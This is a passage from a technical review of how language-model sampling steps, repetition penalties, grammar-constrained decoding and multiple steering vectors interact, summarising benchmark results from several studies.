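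Neither measure captures the interaction between two methods, because neither uses the scores each method gets on its own. A high order-free error can mean that the methods combine badly or that one of them performs poorly on its own.

All these methods change the model's weights, so the figures can't be used to predict how inference-time interventions will combine. Those interventions can still be tested the same way, by trying both orders where there is a choice and measuring how well each method achieves its own goal as well as the model's general ability. For steering, one such choice is whether to compute the vector before or after compressing the model.

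Success at combining weight changes doesn't guarantee success at combining vectors either. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) trained small weight updates for three writing habits (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) and used the Jacobian to turn them into steering vectors. On average across three models, with habits requested alone or in combination, a requested habit appeared 78.2% of the time with the summed weight updates, 42.6% with the vectors made from them and 27.4% with ordinary CAA vectors. The weight updates acted at every layer and the vectors at only one, which probably explains part of the gap. The averages include habits requested alone, so we can't tell from them how much of the rest comes from interaction.

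## Does the order of the sampling steps matter?

Steering and contrastive decoding both change the logits, which the inference engine (the program that runs the model) then turns into a token. The engine usually lowers the scores of repeated tokens, applies temperature, removes unlikely tokens (truncation) and samples from the rest. Engines differ in the order of these steps. Changing the order of temperature and truncation often changes the result, so the same settings can give different text in two engines.

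### Four truncation rules

Each truncation rule decides in its own way which tokens stay in the pool:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token with at least a fraction m of the top token's probability.
- Top-nσ (top-n-sigma) keeps every token whose logit lies within n standard deviations of the highest logit, with the standard deviation taken over the whole vocabulary.

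Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.03, and the temperature is 2. If top-p with p = 0.9 comes first, it keeps two tokens, because 0.70 + 0.22 = 0.92. Temperature then changes their probabilities to 0.64 and 0.36. If temperature comes first, the four probabilities become 0.49, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.10. The first three add up to just under 0.9, so top-p keeps all four, and the two least likely tokens have a combined probability of 0.23.

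| Rule | Tokens kept, truncation first | Tokens kept, temperature 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 2 | 2 |

Top-k depends only on the ranking, which temperature doesn't change. Top-nσ is unaffected because temperature divides the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same number. For min-p, the effect of applying temperature T first is easy to calculate:

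p(w)^(1/T) ≥ m × p(top)^(1/T) is the same condition as p(w) ≥ m^T × p(top)

At temperature 2, a threshold of 0.1 therefore works like a threshold of 0.01. Low temperatures have the opposite effect. At temperature 0.5, the top token's probability in the example rises to 90.4%, so top-p keeps only that token and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

### Raising the temperature from 1 to 2

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies it last. They tested 29 open-weight models with 1 to 122 billion parameters on ten benchmarks, plus a test of retrieving facts from texts of up to a million tokens. Temperature came first in all but one experiment.

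The comparison includes two newer rules. P-less keeps tokens that are at least as probable as the chance that two independent draws give the same token. Top-H adds tokens until the pool's entropy reaches a set share of the full distribution's entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

The pool sizes in the table are medians per step over stories written by ten models. The other columns show how many of 100 real software issues an agent running Qwen3.5-9B resolved, meaning its code passed the project's own tests.

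| Rule | Pool at temperature 1 | Pool at temperature 2 | Resolved at 1 | Resolved at 1.5 | Resolved at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | all | all | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-H, 40% | 1 | 54 | 33 | 25 | 0 |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| P-less | 1 | 21 | 33 | 49 | 50 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 36 | 45 | 51 |

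At temperature 1, the differences are no larger than chance would explain. At temperature 2, top-p keeps most of the vocabulary and the agent resolves no tasks, because one stray character can break a shell command. At temperature 1.5, agents on three Qwen3.5 models produced an average of 6.6 malformed commands per task with top-p and 0.08 with top-nσ. Top-k's pool doesn't grow with temperature, but that isn't enough to prevent errors, because its 50 tokens include unlikely ones at every step and a high temperature makes them more probable.

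The result held on 100 fresh issues. At temperature 2, top-nσ resolved 46, 62 and 53 of them with three Qwen3.5 models, while top-p resolved none. On long competition-maths problems, raising the temperature from 1 to just 1.3 lowered the score of top-p with p = 0.95 from 37.5% to 27.4%, while top-nσ stayed at about 40%.

The model family matters too. With Gemma-4-31B, all the rules resolved about half of the issues at temperature 1.5. In long-form tests at the same temperature, top-p still kept a median of one token for this model, compared with tens of thousands for several others. Roush and colleagues suspect that Gemma's distribution stays peaked because the model caps its final logits, but they didn't test this separately.

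To find out whether the order causes the collapse, they chose the pool at temperature 1 and applied temperature only within it. A judge model rated stories from four models on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2, applied first | Temperature 2, applied last | Temperature 3, applied first | Temperature 3, applied last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
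| Top-k | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Top-H | 4.2 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Min-p | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| P-less | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

With temperature applied last, Top-H, min-p and P-less recovered fully. Top-p recovered only partly, because even at temperature 1 it lets in many unlikely tokens when the model is unsure. Its pool at that temperature has a median of 2 tokens but a mean of 73. Top-p did better on structured tasks graded by fixed rules, where at p = 0.95 and temperature 1.5 it scored 25% with temperature last and 1% with temperature first.

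The rules that still work well at high temperatures do so partly because they limit what temperature can change. At temperature 1, top-nσ keeps only one token at 52% of steps and P-less does so at 93%, and temperature can't affect the choice when only one token is left. People usually raise the temperature to get more variety, but most of these benchmarks don't reward variety, so they are better at showing what the tight rules preserve than how much variety users lose.

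### Ordinary temperatures

Most systems run at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, where the order usually matters little. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, on 50 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without truncation, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 17 to 38 percentage points for six models and by at most 10 for the other seven. Accuracy fell mainly because more answers ran to the length limit or never reached a conclusion, rather than because more reached a wrong one.

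Truncation helped where temperature had already lowered accuracy. Six of the models that La Rosa ran with truncation had stable accuracy, and on these no truncation rule beat plain sampling by more than 3.3 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. With only 50 questions per task, the results can't rule out a gain of up to 9 points.

Order also mattered more at high temperature. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, swapping temperature and truncation changed accuracy by at most 4 points on the seven models in the main test. At 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.0% on MMLU-Pro with temperature before top-p and 37.5% with it after. Hermes-3-8B was an exception, scoring 41.3% at 0.7 with temperature before top-p and 54.7% with it after, but this was the largest of many differences and could be partly chance.

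### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and reported that it beat other rules across benchmarks and temperatures, and that human judges consistently scored it above top-p. Three of the same researchers also worked on the November 2026 study of 29 models, in which min-p did worse than top-nσ at high temperatures.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that the original report had left out a third of the human scores, those for plain sampling. It had also pooled all settings into one test, including a setting with top-p at 0.1, which put top-p at a disadvantage. They instead compared min-p with each alternative separately, at the more diverse settings. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons, but in only one after correction for the number of tests.

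They also ran GSM8K with many combinations of temperature and threshold, giving each truncation rule the same number of attempts. Min-p's best score was about the same as the best score from the other rules. Nguyen and colleagues replied that the prompts followed a format meant only for Llama models. With the standard format, min-p scored higher than the other rules on 2 of 12 models.

They also added the missing scores to their paper, described the less diverse settings as experimental, and ran a second human study with new texts and top-p at 0.9 and 0.95. This study applied temperature before truncation, while the first had applied it after. The new order favours min-p, because its pool grows much more slowly than top-p's as temperature rises. Min-p led in some conditions at temperatures of 2 and 3, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that its texts in those conditions scored lower than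 its texts at lower temperatures.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. Schaeffer and colleagues asked which rule gives the best result at any temperature, and min-p has no clear advantage there. But if someone has already chosen a high temperature and applies it first, min-p preserves output quality better than top-p, as the coding results at temperature 1.5 show. This supports a narrower claim than the original one.

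### Penalties on repetition

Repetition penalties usually act on the logits before truncation. A presence penalty subtracts a constant from every token that has already appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time the token recurs. The most common kind, which many engines call the repetition penalty, instead multiplies or divides by a number θ:

new z = z/θ if z ≥ 0, and θz if z < 0

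Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it does change the effect of a repetition penalty. If a repeated token has a logit of 20, θ = 1.3 lowers it by 4.6 and cuts the token's odds about a hundredfold. Subtracting 15 from every logit first reduces the token's logit to 5, so the same penalty lowers it by only 1.15 and cuts its odds about threefold. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, compared runs with 5 added to every logit and runs with 5 subtracted. At θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the greedily chosen tokens differed, depending on the model. A presence penalty gave identical text in both runs.

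A repetition penalty can damage text that has to repeat, such as the data format JSON, which reuses the same quotation marks, commas and braces throughout. Hollows tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on generating JSON for 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. Applying the penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits brought validity back to 97%, but this version also suppresses repetition less at the same θ.

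DRY, short for Don't Repeat Yourself, is more selective. It penalises a token only if choosing it would continue a sequence that has already occurred. With the default settings, the penalty after a matching sequence of n tokens is

0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2), for n ≥ 2

Matches can't extend across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, and DRY never penalises those tokens. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Repeat Yourself* that DRY reduced the share of steps that continued an earlier sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. Random changes to the logits, made equally often, reduced the share only to 12.1%. On Llama-3-70B, DRY had no clear effect on GSM8K, MMLU or a chat benchmark.

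In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) found that DRY lowered smaller models' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 2.5 to 14.2 points. DRY can hurt worked solutions, probably because they often restate quantities and expressions. Its exemptions for punctuation also let some loops through. In a loop of short JSON fields, no match gets long enough for a large penalty, and all 199 loops that survived DRY in one test had at most seven tokens between exempt tokens. Chen and Wang propose a penalty that grows with the number of times a continuation has occurred. It preserved accuracy on the maths tasks when it replaced DRY's penalty, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs ran to the length limit.

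The order of the steps also affects whether a model can leave a loop. With p = 0.9, top-p removes every alternative once the next token of the loop has a probability of at least 0.9. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 first, that threshold falls to 0.823. Subtracting 2 from the token's logit before a top-p cut at temperature 1 raises the threshold only to 0.985, and above that the model still can't leave the loop. Leaving the loop doesn't guarantee better text. When Roush and colleagues forced eight models to write 16,000-token stories at temperature 1, DRY cut the share that ended in loops from at least 95% to between 27% and 38%, but the judged quality barely changed.

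### Output that must follow a grammar

Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees that complete outputs have a required form, such as valid JSON or a program that a compiler can parse. At each step, a parser lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid output. The software masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens. Sampling this way gives a different distribution over valid outputs from the model's own.

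Suppose a form accepts only "New Delhi" and "Los Angeles". The model starts with "New" 90% of the time and "Los" 10% of the time. It follows "New" with "York" 99% of the time and "Delhi" 1% of the time, and it follows "Los" with "Angeles" 90% of the time. The mask allows both "New" and "Los" at the first step, because each can start a valid answer. If the model picks "New", the mask removes "York" at the second step and the model must pick "Delhi".

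| Output | Model's probability | Among valid outputs | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

The model gives Los Angeles ten times the probability of New Delhi, but after masking, Los Angeles is only one ninth as likely as New Delhi. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule that masking divides each output's probability by the product of the allowed tokens' total probabilities at each step. For New Delhi this product is 1 × 0.01, so masking multiplies its probability by 100.

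The correct probabilities require looking ahead:

new p(w) ∝ p(w) × c(w)

where c(w) is the probability that the model, left to itself, would finish with a valid output after choosing w. In the example c is 0.01 for "New" and 0.9 for "Los". Masking replaces every c above zero with 1. Computing c exactly would mean adding up all possible continuations, so methods for grammar-aligned decoding approximate it or avoid the need for it.

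*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed ASAp, which samples repeatedly, records how much probability led to dead ends, and lowers its estimates of c accordingly. It converges to the correct distribution but can need thousands of samples. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested it by having Llama-3.1-8B write test files for the SQLite database. After 100 samples, ASAp's output was further from the correct distribution than ordinary masking's. Sampling without constraints and discarding invalid files would give the correct distribution, but only 2 of 500 unconstrained files were valid.

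Their own method starts with an output generated with masking, then repeatedly proposes a replacement generated the same way and accepts or rejects it according to the model's own probabilities. In the simplest version, it generates each proposal from scratch. When the current output is "New Delhi", it proposes "Los Angeles" 10% of the time and always accepts. When the current output is "Los Angeles", it proposes "New Delhi" 90% of the time but accepts only one in 90 of those proposals. In the long run it returns "Los Angeles" 91% of the time, which is the correct rate. Every output is valid even if the process stops early, but each proposal requires more generation.

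Masking has to happen before truncation. After "New", a top-p cut at 0.9 or a min-p cut at 0.1 keeps only "York", and if the grammar then forbids "York", no token is left.

### Where an edited distribution enters

A steering vector changes the logits before the sampling steps begin. Contrastive decoding combines two sets of logits right after the forward passes, and penalties, masks, temperature and truncation normally follow. A developer can work out the necessary adjustments from the formulas but should still test them on the actual combination.

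The plausibility constraint is min-p applied to the favoured distribution, so a system with both settings may truncate twice, once before the contrast and once after. A cut made only after the contrast can keep tokens that the contrast has wrongly promoted. It is therefore safer to apply any grammar mask first, then choose the pool of candidate tokens from the favoured run's unedited probabilities, and apply temperature last. If an engine applies temperature T first, changing the min-p threshold from m to m^(1/T) restores the original pool. At temperature 2, a threshold of 0.1 becomes 0.32.

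A contrast can sharpen the distribution, so the temperature needs adjusting. If the subtracted run gives every token the same probability, a contrast with λ = 1 has the same effect as sampling at temperature 0.5. In the first example of this section, a top-p cut after that contrast would keep one token instead of two. Multiplying the temperature by 1 + λ cancels the sharpening exactly in this case. When the subtracted run favors some tokens over others, no formula gives the right temperature, so it needs to be tuned together with λ.

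Under the pure-ratio form, a penalty that multiplies or divides scores by θ has no effect on a token that is equally probable in both runs, because that token's score is zero. A presence penalty does affect it, but has to be subtracted after the contrast, since the same penalty subtracted from both runs beforehand cancels out. Its size also has to be chosen for the new scores.

With steering, the unedited probabilities aren't available unless the software runs the model a second time without the vector. Otherwise, top-p and min-p act on the steered distribution, which may be flatter or sharper than the one their thresholds were chosen for, and the difference can grow with steering strength. Logging how many tokens remain in the pool at each strength would show whether the thresholds still work. In Roush and colleagues' tests without steering, the typical pool size had a rank correlation of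 −0.77 with judged quality across 133 combinations of setting and temperature, and no combination stayed usable above roughly 100 tokens per step.

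## Can several steering vectors be added at once?

Users often want two changes at once, such as short answers in German. If each behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space, adding a German vector and a conciseness vector should produce both. Hewitt calls this idea "composition as addition". It follows a formulation by Chris Olah of Anthropic, in which a model represents the presence of a feature by adding that feature's vector. The effects of small edits nearly add, but useful steering vectors are often large, so their effects may not. Two vectors can also partly cancel before any later layer processes their sum.

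### How two vectors combine

Take two steering vectors u and v, each of length 1, with cosine similarity c. Their sum moves an activation along u by

(u + v) · u = 1 + c

and along v by the same amount. The length of the sum is √(2 + 2c).

| Cosine | Push along each direction | Length of the sum | Strength that restores a push of 1 | Length at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.79 | 0.63 | 1.12 |
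| 0 | 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.89 | 2.50 | 2.24 |

The sum of two steering vectors pushes too hard along both directions if the vectors overlap, and too weakly if they oppose each other. A user can correct either problem by changing the strengths, but the corrected edit is twice as long when the cosine between the vectors is −0.6 as when it is 0.6.

Cosines of roughly this size occur in practice. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared CAA vectors for conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If the vectors in each pair had equal lengths, adding them would deliver 55% of each intended push for the first pair and 146% for the second. The cosines changed with depth, so moving both vectors to another layer changes the conflict but may not remove it. Even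 the vectors for honesty and dishonesty had a cosine of only about −0.52, so adding them would still push along both directions.

Unequal lengths make the problem worse. If v is r times as long as u, the push along u is 1 + rc. At a cosine of −0.45, the push becomes negative once v is more than 2.2 times as long as u, and the sum then suppresses the behaviour u was meant to promote. Among the vectors for five personality traits in the same model, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times at layer 14. Scaling the vectors to the same length prevents the longest from dominating, but vectors of equal length can still differ in their effect on the output.

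The length of the summed vector also affects fluency. Five orthogonal vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 2.2, but if every pair has a cosine of 0.6, the length is 4.1. Most models rescale the residual stream, so a longer edit shrinks everything else in it, including information about the text's topic and grammar. Suppose the original activation and two steering vectors all have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal. After rescaling to length 1, the component along the original activation is 0.71 with one vector added and 0.58 with two. Adding the second vector also shrinks the first one's component from 0.71 to 0.58.

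Ghasemi and colleagues tested summed pairs of trait vectors on Qwen-2.5-7B. As they raised the multiplier from 0.5 to 1 and then 2, coherence fell from 90.1 to 45.8 and then 6.0 on a scale of 100. The average trait rating barely rose, never exceeding 2.16 out of 10, compared with 2.13 at a multiplier of zero.

### Tests of summed vectors

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, using Llama 2 7B Chat and five behaviours: myopia (preferring a smaller reward now), wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. For each, they built a CAA vector from 500 two-option questions, then measured how often the model chose the option that matched the behaviour. When used alone at layer 15, four of the vectors could raise or lower this rate, but the sycophancy vector had almost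 no effect.

They then merged all five into a single vector by summing or averaging them, with or without weighting each by its tuned strength, and either added or subtracted the result, which gave eight variants. Only myopia still showed a substantial effect in the intended direction, and even there, subtracting the weighted sum raised the score instead of lowering it. No merged vector had a substantial effect on wealth seeking, and the effect on opposition to immigration was generally reversed. Some merged vectors made the model give almost the same answer to every question.

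This is strong evidence against the simplest methods, but van der Weij and colleagues did not tune the overall strength of the merged vectors. Averaging the five vectors also cuts each one to a fifth of its original strength.

Ghasemi and colleagues did search for a strength, and for each combination they used the largest one that kept the text coherent. A judge model rated each requested attribute. Averaged over three Llama and Qwen models, CAA improved 95% of the requested tones when there was one, 51% when there were two and 38% when there were three. For personality traits, the figures were 97%, 43% and 38%.

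Part of this drop may come from the scoring. Every tone appears equally often among the pairs, so the unsteered model's average rating should be the same for single tones and pairs. But on Llama-3.2-3B it rose from 3.80 for single tones to 5.06 for pairs, which left less room for improvement. Interference probably still explains much of the drop, because the drop is so large.

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result for summed vectors. The study tested requirements that a program can check, such as language, word count or use of capitals. With two CAA vectors added at layer 10 of Qwen3-8B, 1.6% of answers met both requirements, compared with 90.7% when the prompt stated them. With three vectors, 0.6% of answers met all three, compared with 83.7% for prompts. The few answers that passed had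 an average quality rating of 1.1 out of 5.

It is unclear how much of this failure comes from adding the vectors. Radevski and colleagues chose a common strength of 3 by testing each behaviour alone, but they don't report how often a single vector succeeded. Earlier work found that such vectors do much worse than instructions on checkable requirements even when used alone. If two vectors each met their requirement only 13% of the time, and did so independently, about 1.7% of answers would meet both requirements even without interference.

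### When the sum does something else

Hewitt found a different kind of failure, in which two trained vectors each steered a model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. This counterexample is separate from Hewitt's single vector for four tasks, which concerned steering strength.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose u adds 1 to the first coordinate of an activation and v adds 1 to the second, and both coordinates start at zero. A unit in a later layer computes

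max(0, first coordinate + second coordinate − 1.5)

The result is 0 when only u or only v is added, and 0.5 when both are. The layer can turn that output into a change in any direction, including one that triggers a third behaviour. The cosine between u and v is zero, so checking it would not reveal this interaction.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent found them by searching for directions that produce the desired outputs, so they may not correspond to features the model uses, whereas a difference of averages might. Hewitt sees no good reason to consider averages more natural, since trained vectors steer better and damage the text less, and an average of activations in a high-dimensional space is itself an odd object. Hewitt accepts that a suitable definition of "natural" may exist, but says anyone who thinks the distinction matters should provide one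 that excludes the counterexamples and justify it.

Other work casts doubt on the idea that standard steering vectors match a model's features. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down vectors from four steering methods using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many simpler features. Across 950 concepts and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This result could also mean that the autoencoders missed the right features, so it supports Hewitt's reply only indirectly.

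The counterexample proves that adding vectors isn't safe in general, but the tests of CAA vectors are a better guide to how ordinary vectors behave. The effects in those tests were mostly weak, reversed or incoherent, rather than a clean switch to a third behaviour.

### Making the vectors orthogonal

Several remedies try to reduce the interference. They differ in whether they need gradient training:

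| Remedy | Gradient training |
|---|---|
| Remove the overlap between finished vectors | No |
| Train the vectors to be orthogonal | Yes |
| Add each vector at a different layer | No, but it needs a search for layers and strengths |
| Learn which tokens each vector should change | Yes |
| Rotate activations that point away from the requested behaviours | No |
| Learn an input token that combines behaviours | Yes |

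The simplest remedy subtracts from v whatever part of it lies along u:

v' = v − (u · v) u

Making the pair orthogonal doesn't resolve a conflict between the original vectors. If u and v have a cosine of −0.6, the sum u + v' pushes 1 along u but only 0.04 along v, whereas the plain sum pushes 0.4 along both. Orthogonalising opposed vectors therefore protects the first behaviour but almost removes the push towards the second. It works better at a cosine of 0.6, where the pushes are 1 and 1.24 instead of 1.6 and 1.6.

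Steering vectors can instead be trained to be both effective and orthogonal to each other. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) does this with MAT-STEER, a method that penalises the squared cosine between every pair of vectors. Adding this penalty to the basic training objective raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on TruthfulQA only from 53.8% to 54.4%.

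Orthogonal vectors can still interfere because later layers process them together. The unit in the toy example responds to the combination of two orthogonal vectors, and rescaling makes each of them weaken the other. Orthogonal vectors can also produce the same behaviour. One post reports more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that make a model write code. *The result of averaging the first 20 generated orthogonal vectors*, a comment on that post, discusses why averages of these vectors mostly led to refusals. One hypothesis is that averaging leaves each vector too weak, in which case summing them would be better.

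### Adding vectors at different layers

Van der Weij and colleagues also added the five vectors one at each layer from 11 to 15. Myopia and wealth seeking then responded about as well as they had to single vectors. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less stable, and low strengths moved agreeableness in the wrong direction. At a strength of 1, accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

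Adding the vectors at separate layers worked clearly better than merging them, but the comparison was biased towards separate layers. Van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 strengths from −2 to 2 for the separate vectors and didn't tune the merged ones in the same way. Vectors added at separate layers also still sum, because a vector added at layer 11 is normally still in the residual stream at layer 15. However, the layers in between can respond to the first vector before the next one is added.

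Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, chose a layer for each kind of behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added a language vector at layer 6 and a conciseness vector at layer 14. They tested nine languages on four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and combined language, brevity and relevance into one score. On average, adding the two vectors generally did worse than prompting for a short answer in the target language, and results varied considerably between languages.

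Even some successes were poor answers. When asked how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is, Llama-3.1-8B did not explain herd immunity. It replied only, in one line of faulty German, that vaccines protect against infection, so there is no illness and no pain.

Language vectors combined better with a vector that reduced refusals, and this pair beat the prompt on average in all four models. The prompt was easier to beat there because models often refuse whatever it says. Kang and colleagues never tested a pair at the same layer, so their results can't show that using different layers helped. When they combined all three vectors, they added the conciseness and refusal vectors at the same layer, and the combination still beat the prompt.

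They suggest that vectors may need to be nearly orthogonal to combine well, since the language and refusal vectors overlapped less than the language and conciseness vectors. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding the refusal vector reduced the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it in late layers. This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from a few pairs with prompts of different quality. The overlap between the language and conciseness vectors was also slight, and because it was positive, it should strengthen both effects.

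### Acting only on some tokens

Two vectors can't conflict at a token that only one of them changes. MAT-STEER therefore learns a gate for each behaviour, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation a at that token:

new a = a + Σ G(t) θ(t), where G(t) = sigmoid(w(t) · a + b(t)), summing over behaviours t

Here θ(t) is the steering vector, and w(t) and b(t) are the gate's trained parameters. Training moves activations on bad answers towards those on good ones, while penalties keep the gates nearly closed on good answers and let them open only sparsely on bad ones. After adding the vectors, the method rescales the activation to its original length, so more vectors can't make it longer.

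With vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and social bias all active, Llama-3.1-8B improved on all three tests:

| Test | Unedited | Best other steering method | MAT-STEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.9% | 58.6% | 61.9% |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 48.1% | 54.7% | 57.6% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 51.8% | 58.1% | 60.3% |

The gates seem to matter more than the angles between the vectors. Adding the sparsity penalty to the basic objective raised the TruthfulQA score by 2.9 points, while adding the orthogonality penalty raised it by about 0.5. Removing the final rescaling from the full method lowered the score by 2.1 points. None of these scores comes from one vector used alone, so we can't tell from them how much interference remains.

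MAT-STEER did much worse when Ghasemi and colleagues tested it against their own method. With pairs of personality traits on Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average rating only from 1.42 to 1.51, while summed CAA vectors raised it to 2.04. On another set of prompts, meant to make answers more helpful, coherent and concise, it made the model slightly worse on all three. They used a layer chosen for a different Llama model, which may have put MAT-STEER at a disadvantage.

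Their method, ORBIT, needs contrasting examples but no gradient training. For each behaviour it takes the usual difference of averages and a second direction that captures the largest remaining variation between the examples. It combines all these directions into one subspace, then does the following at each generated token:

1. It measures how far the activation points away from each requested behaviour. Behaviours that the activation already points towards get a weight of zero.
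2. It adds up the behaviours' directions, multiplied by these weights, to get a target direction.
3. It turns the part of the activation inside the subspace to point along the target, without changing its length. Everything outside the subspace stays the same.

Suppose two behaviours have orthogonal directions, and the part of the activation inside the subspace is (−3, −4). The weights are 3 and 4, so the target direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the result is (3, 4). Both components change from negative to positive, and the length is still 5. An optional last step, the boost, pushes further for the behaviours with nonzero weights, which can change the length.

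Averaged over the three models, ORBIT improved 73% of the requested traits in pairs and 67% in triples, while summed CAA vectors improved 43% and 38%. ORBIT's advantage was smaller for tones, at 58% against 51% in pairs and 45% against 38% in triples.

Much of the gain seems to come from the boost. For pairs of traits on Qwen-2.5-7B, rotation alone raised the average rating from 2.13 to 2.43, and adding the boost at its normal size raised it to 3.51. Doubling the boost raised the rating to 4.12, but coherence fell from 82.2 to 56.6. Adding vectors selectively therefore works better than adding them everywhere, but too large a boost still reduces coherence.

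ORBIT's effect also depends on which behaviours are combined. For "concise" and "expert", whose vectors oppose each other, it raised the concise rating on Llama-3.2-3B only from 5.75 to 6.38 and the expert rating only from 7.50 to 7.69. When Ghasemi and colleagues asked for a more casual and less expert tone, two compatible goals, the casual rating rose from 1.50 to 8.19 and the expert rating fell from 7.31 to 1.41. Coherence dropped by about ten points.

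K-Steering, another method for steering several behaviours at once, trains a classifier and uses it to adjust the model's activations. Luke reports in *Steering language models in multiple directions* that K-Steering beat CAA in preliminary tests. But in Ghasemi and colleagues' tests, it usually did worse than CAA and often barely changed the output.

### Learning how to combine behaviours

Radevski and colleagues train an artificial input token for each behaviour instead of adding vectors to activations. Each token is trained so that the frozen model responds to it as it would to a written instruction. They then use pairs of behaviours to train another token that means "and", which they place between the behaviour tokens in the prompt.

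On Qwen3-8B, 90.9% of answers met both requirements with the tokens for pairs used in training, about the same as with written instructions (90.7%). For pairs that included a behaviour held out from that training, the tokens did better, at 76.9% against 71.8%. Placing the behaviour tokens side by side without the extra token gave only 62.1% on those pairs. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the tokens had no advantage over instructions, scoring 67.0% on the held-out pairs against 67.8%.

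## Does steering combine with prompts, contrastive decoding and voting?

People who steer a model usually prompt it too, and may also want to use contrastive decoding or a vote over several answers. Four studies report all four scores needed to measure an interaction (with neither method, each alone and both together). One study combines steering with worked examples, one with written instructions, one with guided decoding and one with random sampling. The evidence on voting is less direct, and for most forms of contrastive decoding, a short calculation is the best guide to how they combine with steering.

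### Worked examples in the prompt

Li and colleagues call ITI "orthogonal" to the choice of prompt and decoding algorithm, which is true in the sense that it can be used with any of them. To test whether the benefits of ITI and prompting add up, they put questions and answers from TruthfulQA into LLaMA-7B's prompt, with and without ITI.

| | Neither | Examples | ITI | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
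| True answers | 31.6% | 49.5% | 49.1% | 53.5% | −13.5 |
| Combined score for truth and informativeness | 30.5% | 49.5% | 43.5% | 51.4% | −11.1 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 25.7% | 32.5% | 25.9% | 32.5% | −0.2 |

Each method alone adds about 18 points to the share of true answers, but together they add only 22. The scores are too far from 100% for a ceiling to explain this shortfall, which remains in log-odds as an interaction of about −0.6. By contrast, Bigelow and colleagues' formula for combining personality vectors with worked examples, which fitted their data well, has no interaction in log-odds.

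The overlap probably arises because both methods use the same kind of material. Each used 5% of the benchmark's questions, the prompt as example text and ITI as data for fitting the vector. Examples alone also beat ITI alone on all three measures, so someone with room in the prompt gains little from adding the vector. The examples do seem to reduce the uninformative answers that ITI can cause. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers gives an estimate of about 89% informative answers with ITI alone and 96% with both.

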